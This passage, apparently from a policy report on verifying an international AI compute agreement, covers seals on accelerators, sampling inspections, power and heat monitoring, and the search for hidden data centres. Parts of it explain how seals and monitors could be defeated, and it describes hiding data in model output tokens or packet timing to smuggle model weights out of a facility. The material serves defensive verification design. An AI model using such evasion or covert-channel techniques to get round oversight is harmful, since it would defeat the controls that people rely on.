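| Rack | 313 | 32 | 81% | A few large pipes or vents for each rack |
| Room | 1 | 10,000 | The room, more than once a day | Existing cooling stays, but its openings need guarding |

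Small enclosures limit the damage from a single breach. Reaching the circuits inside a chip-sized enclosure would also probably take advanced laboratory equipment, such as a focused ion beam, which can cut and reconnect microscopic wires. But each type of accelerator needs its own enclosure design, and the enclosure must let heat escape. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, about as much as a small room heater, so any wall between the chip and its cooler must be very thin and conduct heat well.

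Larger enclosures are quicker to design, because they can follow the standard dimensions of a server tray or a rack. Air cooling needs holes, which an attacker could use. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the holes with a metal-coated foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path to the inside. With liquid cooling, the coolant could stay in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop outside.

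Repairs are the main problem with large enclosures. In the table's example, four racks in five would need opening at least once a year. Petrie and Aarne propose including spare accelerators so that a few failures don't require a repair. If the owner needs only 68 of the 72 accelerators in a GB200 NVL72 rack, it has about a 70% chance of lasting a year unopened at the assumed failure rate. Spares work well in this design because the accelerators connect through central switches. Google's TPUs instead form a grid in which each chip passes data to its neighbours, so one failure disrupts the routes around it.

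Comparing the chips exposed by a breach with the draft agreement's limit on chips outside declared facilities gives a rough measure of how much the breach matters. Opening one server exposes the equivalent of half the limit, opening one rack of H100s twice the limit, and opening one GB200 NVL72 rack more than 11 times the limit.

Sealing a whole room takes the fewest seals, and the IAEA has equipment for this too. Its laser curtain detects anyone entering a defined part of a storage area, so each cask doesn't need its own seal. By the end of 2024, the agency had installed laser curtains at five facilities in four countries. A laser curtain could monitor a storeroom of server trays in the same way. But an intruder who got past it undetected would have access to everything inside, so the trays would probably still need their own seals.

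Sealing each server individually would also strain an inspectorate. A million H100s would need 125,000 seals, almost five times as many as the IAEA verified in 2023. Sealing racks instead would reduce this to about 31,000.

### Sealing hardware that is switched off

Switched-off hardware avoids most of these difficulties. It gives off no heat and needs no power or network cables, so its enclosure needs no vents, foam, coolant pipes or cable openings. Inspectors can put a tray in a plain steel box and seal the lid.

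Repairs also stop when trays are unused. At the assumed failure rate, technicians in the working hall would replace 500 accelerators a year, about 10 a week, and a cheat could hide an illicit opening among those repairs. Nobody has a routine reason to open a box of unused trays, so inspectors can treat any unexplained opening as suspicious without investigating what the technician did inside.

Sweden's planned store for spent nuclear fuel shows how much work frequent sealing creates. Workers there will seal casks before transport and remove the seals on arrival, roughly every day for several decades. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* warns that having inspectors do all of this would heavily burden the IAEA. Current practice lets an operator apply a seal or remove it, but not both, so an inspector still has to do the other step.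 A working data hall with sealed servers would face the same problem at every repair.

Sensors should also give fewer false alarms around idle hardware. A working server heats up and cools down with its workload, and its fans make it vibrate. A stored tray stays still at a steady temperature, so engineers could make the sensors much more sensitive without triggering them by accident.

A switched-off chip can't report on its own condition, so an electronic seal or a mesh with active sensors has to run on a battery, perhaps for years, and inspectors have to replace the battery before it runs out. Passive seals don't need a battery, and neither does a physical unclonable function (PUF), which an inspector can check by briefly connecting power to its circuit.

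These benefits don't extend to halls where inspectors have only disconnected the network. The accelerators there still need cooling and repairs, so inspectors can't fully enclose the servers.

### Tamper evidence as the standard

Ansari argues that hardware controls for AI don't have to be impossible to tamper with, as long as tampering costs more than complying or leaves evidence that others can find. He is responding to critics who dismiss these controls because a determined state could break any of them.

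He divides attackers into three groups. Companies trying to avoid fees or reporting rules would mostly attack firmware and software, which current security methods can in principle protect. Well-funded criminals and other non-state groups could also attack the hardware with equipment sold on the open market, for example by measuring a chip's power use to work out its secrets. For both groups, he thinks it is enough to make cheating more expensive than obeying the rules.

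States have specialised laboratories that can open a chip and edit its circuits. Ansari thinks they could defeat individual chips, but that doing this to thousands would be economically implausible. The aim against a state is therefore to ensure that an attack leaves evidence. Inspectors might find it by examining the hardware, cutting open a sample of chips or comparing them with the register. He compares this approach to the IAEA's.

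The argument is strong for very large training runs and weaker for smaller ones. About 130 H100s using 8-bit numbers could break the draft agreement's training ban in 90 days. A state would have to open 130 enclosures if each held one chip, 17 if each held a server, five if each held a rack of H100s, and one if it held a GB200 rack. The state would need the thousands of chips that Ansari has in mind only for a much larger run, such as one a hundred times the size, which would take about 13,000 H100s over the same 90 days.

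The more enclosures a state breaches, the more likely it is to be caught. Suppose inspectors check every enclosure but have only a 10% chance of noticing each expertly hidden breach. They would have a 10% chance of noticing a single breach, a 41% chance of noticing at least one of five, and an 83% chance of noticing at least one of 17. These figures assume that the chance of noticing each breach is independent of the others. If a state has found a flaw that inspectors can't detect, it can use the flaw on every seal of that type. This is a good reason to use two different types together, as the IAEA does with COBRA and metal cap seals.

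Ansari's point about cost also doesn't apply to switched-off hardware. Editing circuits inside a chip is slow and expensive, but an owner can restart an unmodified chip just by getting past the seal and reconnecting the power. The Los Alamos tests suggest that defeating a seal can be quick and cheap. The security of sealed hardware therefore depends much more on cameras, frequent visits and skilled inspectors than on the cost of the attack.

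Evidence from seals can also be ambiguous. In the year to mid-2025, the IAEA's electronic seals failed in fewer than 0.1% of uses. Even at that rate, a round of checks on 1,250 seals could produce about one failure. A cheating state that needs to open only one rack could blame the broken seal on a fault, and the other states would have to decide whether a single failure justified a confrontation. An agreement would need to settle in advance how to respond to an unexplained failure, for example by having inspectors immediately test everything behind the seal.

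Seals cannot stop a state that no longer cares about getting caught, as the IAEA found at Yongbyon when North Korea wanted its reprocessing plant back. Petrie and Aarne want chips to disable themselves to guard against this kind of overt adversary. Without such a mechanism, tamper evidence is enough for a pause only if the other states can respond before the owner finishes the forbidden work. That is plausible for trays stored abroad but not for a hall that needs only a day.

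According to Ansari, the more serious threat from a state is an attack on the supply chain, such as a hidden flaw added to thousands of chips at the factory. Seals would not reveal it, because nobody tampers with the chips after delivery. The flaw could undermine a lock or monitoring system that relies on the chip, but it would matter little in a chip without power. For switched-off hardware, the greater risk is a flaw in the inspectors' own equipment, such as a reader that accepts a forged seal. Rival states are therefore unlikely to trust each other's seals, but each could fit its own seal to the same door and check it with its own reader.

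## Verifying that hardware stays disabled and that none is hidden

A government that has declared a data hall and shut it down can still cheat by restarting the accelerators where they are or by moving them and using them elsewhere. A power meter would reveal a restart but not a removal, because taking away a switched-off accelerator doesn't change the reading. Checking seals and serial numbers would reveal a removal, but usually not until the next inspection. Other states would need different methods to find accelerators that the government never declared.

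### Checking the hardware against the register

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how inspectors could check that exported chips are still where they should be. Most of the procedure would also work for verifying a shutdown. Before the visit, the owner sends a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, shipping records and the names of the staff who will guide the inspectors. At the site, the inspectors compare the number of chips with the register, read the serial numbers of a random sample and take photographs. Their report lists every discrepancy, with any explanation or proposed correction.

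Accelerators are easier to account for than some nuclear material because inspectors can count them individually, and a missing one can't be a measurement error. The IAEA's safeguards glossary distinguishes *item facilities*, where nuclear material stays in separate pieces that inspectors can count and identify, from plants that process loose material. At those plants, measurements and records rarely agree exactly, so inspectors have to judge whether a small shortfall is an error or a theft.

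An owner may be able to replace disabled hardware with a fake. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to the indictment, as Avellar and Grunewald describe it, the scheme used non-working replica servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for equipment that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during an inspection.

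A shutdown would make this trick easier, since nobody expects a switched-off server to run. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that equipment works and to look for altered labels. A stronger test is to power up a chip and verify its identity using its built-in cryptographic key. Inspectors could do this for every accelerator just before sealing it, then rely on the seals and retest a few accelerators at each visit. If a seal or serial number didn't match the records, they would test everything behind that seal and review the camera footage since the last visit.

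Remote location checks, which time a chip's reply to a signal, don't work on a chip with no power or network connection. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a method that would, in which inspectors pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby embassy or consulate. An owner who had moved the chips to another country would struggle to meet the deadline. The burden on working data centres would be small, because they already have procedures for swapping out faulty chips. In a sealed hall, however, every request would mean breaking and replacing a seal, so the method would suit occasional checks there better than routine ones.

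### How many racks to check

Inspectors may not have time to examine every seal carefully, so they would normally check a random sample. Suppose a site has *N* sealed racks, the owner has broken into *M* of them, and inspectors check *n*. If an inspector who examines a broken seal notices the damage with probability *p*, the chance of detecting at least one violation is approximately:

1 − (1 − *pn*/*N*)<sup>*M*</sup>

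Each violated rack has an *n*/*N* chance of being in the sample and a *pn*/*N* chance of being both sampled and caught, so it goes undetected with probability 1 − *pn*/*N*. The owner gets away with the violation only if all *M* violated racks go undetected, which has probability (1 − *pn*/*N*)ᴹ. The chance of detection is therefore 1 − (1 − *pn*/*N*)ᴹ.

For example, 100,000 accelerators fill 1,389 GB200 NVL72 racks. Suppose the owner has opened 14 racks, about 1% of the total, and inspectors check 200. If they never miss a broken seal on a rack they check, *pn*/*N* is 0.144, and the chance that they find none of the 14 opened racks is 0.856<sup>14</sup>, or about 11%. The chance that they find at least one is therefore about 89%. If they notice only 80% of the broken seals they examine, that chance falls to 82%.

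The formula is approximate because it treats the selection of each rack as independent, whereas selecting one rack slightly lowers the chance of selecting another. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026), a paper on auditing data, gives an exact formula for the chance of selecting at least one bad item. For the 14 racks with *p* = 1, the two formulas' results differ by about a tenth of a percentage point. The IAEA also uses an approximation to choose its sample sizes. Two of its statisticians, Krieger and Burr, found in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that an exact calculation would save at most three samples in any case relevant to its inspections.

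The IAEA chooses its samples to find at least one defective item if the defective items together could yield a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly the amount needed for a first bomb. Inspectors of AI hardware could similarly base *M* on the number of racks needed for a forbidden training run. The table does this for the draft agreement's ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, with 1,389 racks and *p* = 0.8. It assumes the racks run at 40% of their 16-bit speed.

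| Racks violated | Time they need to break the ban | Chance of detection if inspectors check 200 | Racks to check for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 days | 12% | Impossible in one visit |
| 6 | 27 days | 52% | About 550 |
| 14 | 11 days | 82% | About 260 |
| 50 | 3 days | Over 99% | About 80 |

An owner who uses fewer racks is harder to catch but takes longer to finish. An owner using a single rack for 160 days would face about five monthly inspections, which together would have a 46% chance of detecting the use.

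Inspectors' skill (*p*) matters as much as the number of racks they check (*n*), because both have the same effect in the formula. If experts hide their tampering so well that inspectors notice only one broken seal in ten, the chance of catching the 14-rack violation falls to 18%. Inspectors must also choose the racks at random and keep the selection secret beforehand, because an owner who knew which 200 racks were next could tamper only with others.

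The number of checks needed depends mainly on the share of the total stock involved in the violation. Suppose *M* items out of a total of *N* are in violation, and checking one of them has a probability *p* of revealing it. When *M* is large, inspectors need to check roughly 2.3*N*/(*pM*) items for a 90% chance of detection. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) applies this kind of estimate to a hypothetical world with 2.5 billion AI chips. If a violation used 100,000 chips for a year, inspectors would have to examine about 58,000 chips a year. If it used 10,000, they would have to examine about 580,000. For comparison, the paper estimates that the IAEA examines about 140,000 items a year when it takes inventories.

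Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) estimates how many inspectors would be needed for a different scheme, in which working chips keep records of their activity and inspectors read the records of a sample. With 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would need to check about 232,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of catching a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP within a month of its end. At 1,000 chips per inspector per year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 active inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. By the same calculation, enforcing the draft agreement's ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would take about 2,300 inspectors.

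### Continuous checks on power, heat and movement

Sampling may reveal a violation too late. The 14 racks could finish a forbidden run in 11 days, so a monthly inspection might find the broken seals only after the owner had copied the new model elsewhere. Instruments that report continuously can reveal a restart within minutes.

Power meters work best in a hall that is fully shut down. The circuits that feed its accelerators should carry almost nothing, so a running GB200 NVL72 rack, which draws about 120 kilowatts, would be obvious. Even a single tray, at roughly 7 kilowatts, would show up. At a running site that draws 100 megawatts, the same rack adds only about 0.1%. A good utility meter can be wrong by 0.2%, or 200 kilowatts at that load, and the site's consumption may change by megawatts as jobs start and stop. A site with some halls running and others shut down would therefore need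 a separate meter for each hall.

A meter measures only the electricity that passes through it. An owner could run a cable around it or bring in a generator, so inspectors would also measure heat. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, and a rack drawing 120 kilowatts gives off the same heat as 80 portable heaters. Temperature sensors in the air and on the coolant pipes would detect that heat in a cold hall, whatever the source of the power. In a working hall, the heat from one more rack would be as hard to pick out as its electricity use.

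Unlike meters and temperature sensors, cameras can show someone carrying accelerators out. Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing each camera in view of at least one other, so that anyone who covers or moves a camera appears on a second recording. They worry that an owner could replace the live picture with an AI-generated one. To make this harder, each camera could hold a cryptographic certificate in its hardware, and inspectors could ask staff to do something unexpected, such as hold up a code. Inspectors have monitored inactive equipment by camera before. In Iraq, United Nations inspectors installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands to confirm that nobody was using the stands for prohibited work.

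These instruments should be independent of one another and have their own batteries, like the sensors in a tamper-responsive enclosure. They also need separate communication links, so that one broken link doesn't cut them all off.

### Iran's cameras and the loss of continuity of knowledge

Inspectors use the term *continuity of knowledge* for an unbroken record, from seals, cameras or other sensors, that nothing has changed since they last checked. This lets them rely on an old count without repeating it. When Iran removed monitoring equipment in 2022, inspectors could no longer rely on their earlier counts of what that equipment had monitored.

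The Iran Primer's *JCPOA Faces "Fatal Blow"* reports that cameras monitored Iran's centrifuge production, uranium mines and storage sites under the 2015 nuclear agreement. In June 2022, Iran disconnected 27 of them in retaliation for a censure by the IAEA's board, according to the Arms Control Association. About 40 others stayed in place under a separate agreement, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told diplomats that after three to four weeks the gap would compromise the agency's knowledge of the programme, leaving its state "anybody's guess".

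The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (September 2025) reported that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge about the production and stock of centrifuges and their main parts, and would not be able to restore it. Inspectors could still enter the enrichment plants, and until June 2025 they knew that more than 20,000 centrifuges were installed there. But they didn't know how many others Iran had made and stored elsewhere. More visits to the declared plants would not have told them, because inspectors can count only what the owner shows them.

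A similar gap in monitoring under an AI agreement would cause different problems depending on what the cameras had been watching. If the cameras were in a storeroom, inspectors could return, count the trays, check that they were genuine and seal them again. This would restore the inventory but not show whether someone had used the trays in the meantime. A hall of 10,000 H100-equivalents could break the draft agreement's training ban in about 28 hours using 8-bit numbers, or about three days using 16-bit numbers, and the finished model would fit on a few storage drives. If the cameras were in a chip factory, inspectors could no longer be sure how many accelerators existed, which is the same difficulty as in Iran.

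Iran's case also shows that disabling equipment by force can disrupt verification. Israel, later joined by the United States, attacked Iranian nuclear sites between 13 and 24 June 2025. The attacks badly damaged the enrichment plants, but the IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran then suspended cooperation. Just before the attacks, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, close to weapons grade. In November, the agency still had not been able to verify that stockpile, according to the Associated Press (2025).

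### Finding hardware that nobody declared

Even flawless inspections of declared sites can miss the main violation. The IAEA's early system concentrated on checking facilities. Avellar and Grunewald write that this contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency then began to consider a much broader range of information about each state.

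*How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten, examines this problem for AI hardware, starting from the principle that any set of chips large enough to break an agreement must be under control. Enforcers must therefore stop monitored facilities from breaking the rules (*prevent escape*), make sure that new chips go only to monitored facilities (*prevent uncontrolled resource acquisition*), and find existing chips outside the system (*detect hidden capacity*). For each task, Koopmanschap and Barten consider whether enforcement would still work as the computing needed for a violation fell. They call the level of computing at which enforcement fails the *enforcement breaking point*.

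They expect the controls on monitored facilities to remain effective. Inspectors can check each chip or cut its power even if a violation needs only a few chips, although the cost rises as more owners become able to break the rules.

Controls on new chips also look strong for now, because the supply chain depends on so few companies. ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced circuits. As a last resort, states could halt chip production. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers a secret chip supply chain very difficult to build, and suggests inventory audits at the factories. These audits would also help with the search for hidden chips, since inspectors could subtract the number declared or destroyed from the number produced.

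That calculation is harder for chips that companies sold before any agreement existed. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Epoch counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and has located facilities that house about 3 million of them, or 15%. It looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so a determined search would find more. It has also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, though knowing who owns a chip doesn't necessarily reveal where it is.

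Of the other 4.5 million chips, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. This is a rough and very high upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

Satellites can find large data centres mainly because of their cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt facility fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery, which are rare on buildings that small. A 1-megawatt facility can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A 100-kilowatt facility fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units. The table shows how long a facility of each size would need for a forbidden run, assuming its chips run at 40% of their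 16-bit speed. The 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP ceiling comes from two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare.

| Hidden facility | Power | Detection by satellite if nobody conceals it | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Mostly reliable | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Unreliable | 1 month | 79 years |
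| 100 H100-equivalents | 100 kW | Infeasible | 9.5 months | 790 years |

The 10-megawatt limit rests on one small study, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. Joshua Clymer tested a program that classifies satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below it, the largest of which was 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are too few to establish a precise limit, and intelligence agencies may do better with methods they don't publish.

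Electricity records become less useful at about the same sizes. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough to investigate individually, although smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also use large, steady amounts of power. A hidden 100-kilowatt cluster would be one of millions of ordinary commercial customers. Outsiders can't monitor the heavy traffic of a training run, because it stays inside the building. Vibration sensors have to be close to the site, so they are useful for checking a suspected site but not for searching a country.

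These estimates assume that the owner isn't trying to hide the hardware. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the larger size difficult to conceal. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, conclude that a large undersea data centre would be hard to detect once it was running. Other states would be much more likely to notice its construction, which requires specialised shipyards and cable-laying ships. An undersea data centre would also be very hard to maintain. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days. Teague and colleagues therefore think an owner would more likely build on land, where technicians can reach the equipment.

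Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the computing needed for a violation falls, the search for hidden capacity will be the first task to fail. The other two tasks concern chips that inspectors already know about or can follow from the factory. Searchers have to notice a facility before they can check it, and a smaller facility uses less power, needs cooling that is less unusual, employs fewer people and leaves fewer records. Better algorithms make smaller facilities sufficient by reducing the computing needed for a given capability.

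The table supports this conclusion, but the result depends heavily on the rule. With a ceiling of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, a hall just small enough to escape satellite detection would need years to break the rule. The draft agreement's ceiling is a thousand times lower, so 100 hidden H100s could pass it in under ten months. The draft also sets a limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside declared facilities. That is less than 1/600 of what satellites can reliably find, so enforcing the limit would depend mostly on sales records, informants and intelligence work. Scher and colleagues plan to combine many such sources, including mandatory reporting, supply-chain records and whistleblowers.

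The search for hidden chips is easier if new chips can't reach hidden sites, because searchers then have to deal only with the chips that existed when the agreement started. Those chips will wear out and can't easily be replaced, so the danger is greatest in the first few years, unless better algorithms increase the usefulness of the surviving chips faster than chips fail.

### After an alarm

An alarm from a meter or a broken seal is a reason to look more closely, but it will often have an innocent cause. Suppose that in a given month there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an owner restarts a hall and a 1 in 20 chance that a power sensor gives a false alarm. Even if the sensor never misses a restart, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. If a heat sensor with the same error rate also gives an alarm, the probability of a real restart rises to 29%. If a third such sensor does too, it rises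 to 89%. These figures hold only if the sensors' false alarms have unrelated causes, which is another reason to keep the sensors independent.

The response could therefore begin with the quickest and least intrusive check. Avellar and Grunewald propose starting with remote measurements and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. In a sealed hall, staff could carry a camera to the suspect rack within the hour, following an inspector's directions. If the picture was inconclusive, inspectors would visit and test the hardware.

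To check a suspected undeclared building, inspectors need the right to a *challenge inspection*, a short-notice visit to a site that another party names. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include this right. States may be reluctant to use it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed challenge inspections since 1997, but no member requested one in the first 25 years. A false accusation embarrasses the accuser, and the visit may expose commercial or military secrets unrelated to the agreement. The accused state can also refuse entry. Shavit suggests treating a refusal as a sign of guilt in itself, as financial auditors do, but a state might refuse in order to protect legitimate secrets at the site.

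Koopmanschap and Barten analyze detection but do not cover the response. To prevent a violation, the response has to come within the reversal time plus the length of the forbidden job. Suppose sensors detect a restart at once, inspectors arrive after a day and governments take another two days to agree on what to do. Three days is too long if the hall can restart in minutes and break the training ban in 28 hours using 8-bit numbers. It is fast enough if the owner first has to recover accelerators from another country, or if the dangerous run takes four months.

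The IAEA plans its inspections around similar deadlines. It aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month (IAEA, 2026), and it sets the frequency and intensity of its checks accordingly. Its glossary distinguishes a *shut-down* facility, which still contains nuclear material and could restart quickly, from a *closed-down* one, where the material is gone. A facility counts as *decommissioned* only when the essential equipment is also gone or unusable. An AI inspectorate could use similar grades. A hall with its accelerators still in the racks would need continuous monitoring, while occasional visits might be enough for an empty one.

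Governments also need a response that works in the time available. Scher and colleagues list sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, disruption of the forbidden project. Sanctions can't stop a run that ends the next day, and they can deter one only if the owner expects to be caught and punished. An agreement could at least speed up the response by settling in advance who may enter a hall after an alarm, and how many hours the owner can keep them out before the other parties treat the alarm as a violation.

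## Disabling hardware compared with monitoring its use

Inspectors can easily check that a data hall is switched off, but the hall then serves no customers and earns nothing. Letting it run preserves its value, but inspectors then have to distinguish permitted from forbidden computing on the same chips. To do so, they need evidence about what the chips are calculating, which the owner has good reasons to keep secret.

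Monitoring how hardware is used could require intrusive checks that inspectors at a shut-down hall do not need. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the owner would have to give the technical body supervised access to all the training code and data before a medium-sized training run. The American and Chinese inspectors at the site could each refuse the run or demand changes.

Some other industries already have permanent inspectors. Scher and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two at each commercial nuclear power plant, and that American meat producers can't slaughter animals without an inspector on site. But an inspector can learn little about what chips are doing by watching them, so most monitoring designs rely on instruments that record the chips' activity and on other computers that check the record.

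### Network taps and sampled reruns

Mauricio Baker of RAND and four co-authors set out one such system in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. In outline, it would work like this:

1. The owner declares each job, including its code, data and results.
2. Network taps, which are devices attached to the cables between servers or racks, log a random sample of the data passing through. Inspectors compare the log with the traffic that the declared job should have produced.
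3. Inspectors pick random segments of the job, and a separate *trusted cluster* runs them again to see whether it gets roughly the same results.
4. Sensors measure the chips' power use, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. Inspectors use the readings to estimate how much computing the chips did, then check that the declared jobs account for nearly all of it.

To protect the owner's secrets, the inspectors would supply and secure the computers in the trusted cluster, while the owner guarded the room and controlled what information left it.

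Sampling reduces the computing needed for reruns. Suppose an owner divides the record of a training run into 1,000 segments and forges 50 of them to hide other work that the chips were doing. If inspectors rerun 50 segments at random and always recognise a forgery, they have about a 93% chance of finding at least one. The reruns use only 5% of the original run's computing.

Reruns test only the work the owner declares. An owner could truthfully declare one job and secretly run another on the same chips, so the system also needs sensors. A hidden job would make the declared one seem too slow, or make the chips use more power than the declared job requires. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), part of a new line of research on this problem, cites recordings from Nvidia H200 chips in which training is hidden within declared work for customers.

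Measurements from outside a chip are never exact, and at a large site a small error can hide a lot of computing. If inspectors can account for 99% of the computing at a site with 100,000 H100s, the missing 1% equals the work of 1,000 chips. That is enough to break the draft agreement's training ban in about 12 days. At a site with 1,000 H100s, the missing 1% equals the work of only 10 chips, and breaking the ban would take more than three years.

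Reducing the error requires more equipment. Baker and his co-authors think inspectors might need a sensor or tap for every data-centre chip, which would mean making and installing millions of devices. Taps that capture all the traffic between accelerators would also require changes to proprietary hardware, some of it in the same package as the chip. Taps placed further away are easier to install but capture less traffic. The owner would have to leave the traffic unencrypted or share the key.

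Security features inside the chips could reveal more than any outside device, but their security record is poor. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the relevant technologies. Engineers often can't fix such flaws in finished chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* puts the cost of replacing 4 million H100s at $120 billion.

Baker et al. say that many of these technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested. They expect owners to be able to bypass the technical methods until substantial progress is made.

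### Fingerprinting what enters and leaves

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring the data that enters and leaves the cluster instead. Every cable connecting the cluster to the outside would pass through a gateway that calculates a *hash* of the data, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the owner would keep the data. Later, the inspectors would choose some hashes at random, and the owner would have to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which would check it without showing it to the inspectors. The owner couldn't substitute an innocent version because its hash would not match.

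Neither side has to trust the other's processors. An optical splitter gives the owner a copy of everything that goes to the inspectors, so the owner can confirm that only hashes leave the building. The gateway also overwrites spare fields in the traffic and changes packet timing, since the owner could otherwise hide messages in either. It uses random numbers that the two sides generate together, so neither can plant a message in them.

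The largest remaining gap is in the AI model's answers. Two honest runs of the same model can differ slightly, so the facility has to tolerate small differences, and an owner could use these to hide about 0.1 bits of data in each token. With 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the model's output exactly reproducible would largely close the gap, and Cankaya and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that this is practical at scale.

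The gateway is meant to stop the results of forbidden work from leaving, not to stop the work itself. An owner could still train a forbidden model, use it inside the building and send out a very short answer. The design also assumes that guards have closed every other route out, such as a hidden radio, so it needs much of the physical security of a sealed hall as well as the monitoring.

Cankaya and colleagues write that the design still needs empirical validation. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, roughly 1/2,500 of the capacity of a typical link at the edge of a data centre. Other researchers, however, have built similar filters that run at full speed. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

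### How soon monitoring could be ready

Harack, Trager and colleagues concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance* (University of Oxford, July 2025) that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Their scheme has two main parts. Engineers would install special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres, and states would build a data centre, verified by all sides, to run checks without exposing secrets.

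Harack and colleagues base their estimate on difficult conditions. They assume that developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms improve fast, and that the rules also cover secret military work. States might be able to verify a simple ban on large training runs sooner.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes a system meant to be deployed in weeks or months. The system combines taps, hashes and random checks, and most of its parts are already on sale. The short timetable is a design requirement, and nobody has shown that a working system can meet it. The hardware would also need continuous guarding, because seals are only one layer of the proposed defence.

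### What idle hardware costs

At the draft agreement's price of about $31,250 per H100, a site with 100,000 idle H100-equivalents has about $3.1 billion of unused hardware. Spread evenly over a five-year useful life, that is $625 million a year, or $1.7 million a day.

This figure covers only the chips' loss of value and leaves out the building, the network and any profit the chips would have earned above their own cost. The owner would save some electricity. At an assumed six cents a kilowatt-hour, a site drawing 100 megawatts would save about $53 million a year, less than a tenth of the loss.

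A worldwide shutdown would cost far more. If each of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counts were worth as much as an H100, together they would lose about $126 billion in value a year. That assumption is crude, because the chips differ widely in age and price.

Monitoring also costs money, but probably much less. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests that governments and companies will accept a retrofit only if it costs less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. For 100,000 H100s, these limits are about $313 million, which the site would lose in six months of sitting idle, and $31 million, which it would lose in 18 days. The comparison somewhat understates the cost of monitoring, because the percentages are targets and may leave out the cost of guards and inspectors.

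### Who pays

The draft agreement's power-off rule has no provision for payment, so the chips' owners and their investors and lenders would bear the loss first. The owners' customers would lose services, including those in countries that own no chips and had no say in the decision.

Scher and colleagues suggest compensation for owners who move their chips to monitored sites. A government could buy the chips, or let the owner keep them and subsidise the electricity. An electricity subsidy would not help an owner whose chips have to stay off, so owners of idle chips would need cash. The United States and China would at first fund the coalition's regular budget, but the draft does not provide for compensating owners from that budget.

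The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Scher and colleagues mention such takings as one legal route to gathering chips in declared facilities. If the government seized chips or moved them to its own warehouse, it would very probably have to pay for them.

It is less clear whether the government would owe compensation for ordering chips switched off, because the owner still has them. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court refused compensation to the owners of gold mines that the government had closed during the Second World War, partly because the government had not taken possession of the mines. When a rule only restricts how owners use their property, courts usually weigh the financial harm, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's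 action. A shutdown that lasted for most of a chip's useful life would give the owner a better claim than a brief one.

This could push a government towards locking the power off and leaving the trays in place, which is the weaker measure but would probably cost the Treasury less than taking them away. Congress could remove the incentive by promising the same compensation for both.

### Disabling first and reopening later

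One way to combine the two approaches is to switch off all large clusters when an agreement starts, then reopen each one once inspectors can verify its use. The restraint would begin immediately and would not depend on unproven instruments. Owners would have a strong reason to help develop monitoring, since each month of delay would cost them about $52 million per 100,000 H100s.

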